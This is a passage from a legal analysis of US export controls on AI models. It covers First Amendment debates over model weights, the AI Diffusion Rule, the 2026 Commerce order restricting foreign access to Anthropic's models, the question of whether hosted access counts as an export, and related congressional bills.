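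Weights are harder to defend as speech than any of this code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function primarily as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on transmitting weights targets the dangerous capabilities they enable, not anything they express. Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to the strongest protection as "pure speech", though it concedes that the point is contestable. Rozenshtein's argument is stronger, because the fact that a model can produce speech does not mean that distributing its weights expresses anything.

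The ACLU and its co-signatories acknowledged the debate over weights but replied that the bill covered the whole AI system, including its source code. BIS could have met that objection by requiring licences for weights alone. They also argued that, even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would need more than "speculative supposition" that AI systems add appreciably to the risk of weapons or cyber attacks. That was a reasonable criticism in May 2024, but the biological expertise that the developers disclosed in 2025 has weakened it. The government would still have to show what an open release adds to the dangers already posed by other available models, including foreign ones.

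Judges might not demand much proof of danger. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups and deferred heavily to the government's judgement of the danger. But Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

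Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Vagle argues that legislators need not wait for an answer if they build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights. The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government must bear the burden of justifying the refusal. Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence for any reason they like.

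The ENFORCE Act contained none of these protections. It set no deadline for a licensing decision and no standard for granting a licence, and it would have operated under a statute that exempts BIS from most ordinary court review. A court that regarded weights as speech would have found much the same faults in it that the *Bernstein* panel found in the encryption rules. Adding the protections would have made licensing somewhat slower and less secret, since the government would have had to defend each refusal before a judge, possibly with classified evidence. But the licensing system would have been much more likely to survive a ruling that weights are speech.

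### What export controls can do after publication

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor BIS can get the copies back. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control at that point but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Existing export law may still apply to some uses of models whose weights are public. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of advanced chips, which BIS already controls. An American who adapts a public model for a foreign military or intelligence service may need a licence for that help, even though the model is free to download. If a company trains a published model further and keeps the new weights to itself, the exclusion for published software does not cover the new weights.

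None of these measures would stop a small group from running a modest model on ordinary computers, which is the main worry with biological weapons. An export control could keep the weights from such a group only if it applied before the developer released them, and that kind of control is the most open to challenge as a prior restraint.

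## Controls imposed on AI models without the bill, 2025 and 2026

Congress let the ENFORCE Act expire on 3 January 2025. Ten days later, BIS put model weights on its control list, relying on the statute the bill would have amended.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and dealt mostly with advanced chips. It also created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, unless the developer had published them. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would have refused by default.

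BIS used the amount of training computation as a rough measure of a model's capabilities, and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control models below the threshold because copies of their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

Companies based in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could have received controlled weights without a licence in most of the world if they met security standards for storing them. According to National Law Review, these companies also needed no licence to let their permanent foreign employees work with the weights.

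The rule exempted open-weight models. BIS knew of no published model above the threshold, and it judged that "for now" the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. This exemption matched McCaul's assurance about open models, though BIS's judgment was provisional. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so a Chinese laboratory could in principle have freed an American model from the control by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

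AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, lists ECRA first among the authorities BIS cited, ahead of IEEPA and executive orders. BIS controlled model weights on the ground of "regional stability", which it had already used for advanced chips. Controls on that ground did not require the interagency search for emerging technologies in section 1758. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so BIS was also claiming power over some foreign models.

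Hosted access faced no new restrictions. BIS reasoned that if it controlled where companies stored the weights, people everywhere could safely keep using even the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces. In its guidelines for approved data centres, BIS allowed hosted access unless the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States, but it did not explain what legal power the government would use to do so.

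No company ever had to comply with 4E091, and no court ruled on whether ECRA allowed it. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS staff not to enforce it. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a rule to replace parts of the original, but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). BIS formally rescinded the original rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

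Because of this delay, 4E091 was almost certainly still part of the regulations in June 2026, although much of the legal commentary on the Anthropic order treats the rule as already gone. Commerce had told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that the framework would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished a new rulemaking. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, GAO concluded that the framework was still legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

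Entry 4E091 would not have achieved what Commerce wanted in June, because it covered weights and Anthropic was selling access to models on its own servers. It also exempted permanent foreign employees of American companies, whom the June order included. At most, the government could have cited the entry as evidence that the regulations already treated the weights of advanced models as technology.

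### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Officials were concerned that users could bypass the safeguards and use the models for cyber attacks.

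The restriction applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. Within hours it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the original order. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to a letter from five senators that Sen. Gillibrand's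 office (2026) published.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Earlier "is informed" letters often concerned particular buyers in China.

### The powers Commerce cited

Mayer Brown identifies two substantive grounds in the letter. One was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the order covered every foreigner, including people in countries such as Canada.

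The government could have replied that users can easily share accounts and hide their locations. This might justify restrictions well beyond the listed countries, but it is a much weaker reason for barring Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew.

The other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of section 1758 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies, including by informing a person that an export needs a licence. It let Lutnick act before BIS wrote a full rule, but it applies only to technologies that agencies have already identified through the section's interagency process. If the agencies had never identified the models, this ground would fail even if the danger was real. It is also subject to section 1758's exception for informational materials.

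Members of Congress also asked Commerce about a third provision, 50 U.S.C. 4813(a)(15), under which the department maintains a process for telling people individually that they need a licence. That provision supports using a letter, but it does not settle whether the activity described in the letter is an export, which was the hardest question about the order.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

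Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described Lutnick's order as applying export law to the "mere usage" of a model. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the legal framework was "facially plausible" but that its strength depended on exactly what the government was controlling.

Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them, not ordinary users of a hosted model. He warns that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

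The government might have had more success arguing that the models' answers were subject to export controls. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's outputs could qualify as technology under the EAR's broad definition. The control list already covers technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. If a model gave a foreign user detailed instructions for building such software, the answer might be a controlled export.

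That argument would support a control on particular answers, or on a model that could not be stopped from giving them, but it would not easily support a ban on using the model to draft a contract. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to justify a complete ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

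*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. The deemed-export rule applies only if there is a "release", and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such use as a release of the model.

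The essay addresses an objection based on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the regulations already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. It would be odd to treat every conversation with a model as a deemed export because someone could laboriously imitate the model.

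The Harvard Law Review essay is more persuasive than the government on hosted access, which it argues is not an export. Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. BIS's advisory opinions on remote computing support this view, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website after the order. The government's case was much stronger for employees who handled weights. Even there, Commerce omitted a step in its case, because according to Mayer Brown the letter did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

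The essay is less persuasive about Anthropic's possible defences. It suggests that the published exclusion might have protected the company, but Anthropic had never published the weights, and selling answers from a program is different from making the program public. It also treats the Berman Amendment as limiting IEEPA but not BIS's rules, overlooking the ECRA provisions that extend the limit to BIS.

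### The lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers sued the government before Commerce lifted the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes tools for litigators, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company employed Canadian software developers in Canada and called the loss of Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential".

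Legion asked the court to set the order aside. Its complaint alleged that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. A ruling could have clarified whether hosted access is an export and how far the Berman Amendment protects AI models.

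The court never reached those questions because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The order shows what Commerce is willing to do, but the case did not settle whether the law allows it. Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer, and that developer or a customer would have to bring a new challenge.

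### What Congress asked and what Commerce answered

The first reactions in Congress were cautious. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* reported that Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, supported treating advanced cyber capabilities as a security matter but worried about cutting off American companies and allies. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said political appointees were making decisions that experts should make.

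Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick more precise questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. They also asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence risk, and whether models still available, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities.

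Committee members raised the Anthropic order with Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July. His prepared statement in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) did not mention it. S&P Global (2026) reported his reply that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because "is informed" letters do not follow the procedure for licence applications.

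Kessler's reply works for the military-intelligence regulation, under which BIS can send a letter on its own, but not for section 1758. If no other agency helped identify the models as an emerging technology, section 1758 looks like a very weak ground for the letter.

Kessler also told the committee that the government had based the order on its own assessment of the risk, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models. When asked whether the administration would set public rules for evaluating advanced models across the industry, Kessler replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

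Meanwhile, the administration was relying on a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a framework that let developers show the government their models up to 30 days before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A company deciding whether to volunteer would have to consider that, even if it doubted a court would uphold such an order. OpenAI had already limited the release of its newest model on 26 June, after discussions with the administration.

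On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote in a letter published by Gillibrand's office that a predictable process for evaluating advanced models "requires a statutory framework". They asked which legal powers the administration meant to use, whether it would again restrict foreigners inside the United States, and how a company could contest an order. They accepted that the government might have had a real security concern, but argued that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models.

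### The bills before Congress

The senators were asking for a new system. Two bills already before Congress dealt with narrower problems and rested on different assumptions about BIS's existing power.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act again in January 2026. The bill is based on the premise that BIS lacks power over remote access under current law. If the bill had been law in June, it would have greatly strengthened Commerce's claim over hosted access. It would not by itself have justified applying a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to Canadians, or supplied the missing interagency process.

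The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) showed in November that it could regulate some remote access without the bill. The rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also required licences for advanced chips going to data centres that would supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS did this by controlling the chips, which are physical goods, and what their owners do with them. This method does little to control foreign access to a model like Fable 5 running on a server in Virginia, because a foreigner can use the model without any chip leaving the country.

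McCaul's April 2026 bill, H.R. 8284, rests on the opposite assumption, that BIS already has the power to send "is informed" letters and needs limits on how it uses them. McCaul called the letters "shadow regulations" in *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), published by his office. The bill would require BIS to turn them into public rules and would give the defence, state and energy departments a formal part in the decisions.

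McCaul wrote the ENFORCE Act, which would have made it easier for BIS to send such letters about AI, so his complaint is a notable change of emphasis. He was speaking seven weeks before the Anthropic order, mostly about chips, but the complaint fits that order closely. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat and another sponsor of the bill, likewise objected to making policy by private letter.

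Unlike the ENFORCE Act, neither bill would define which AI models are dangerous enough to control. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
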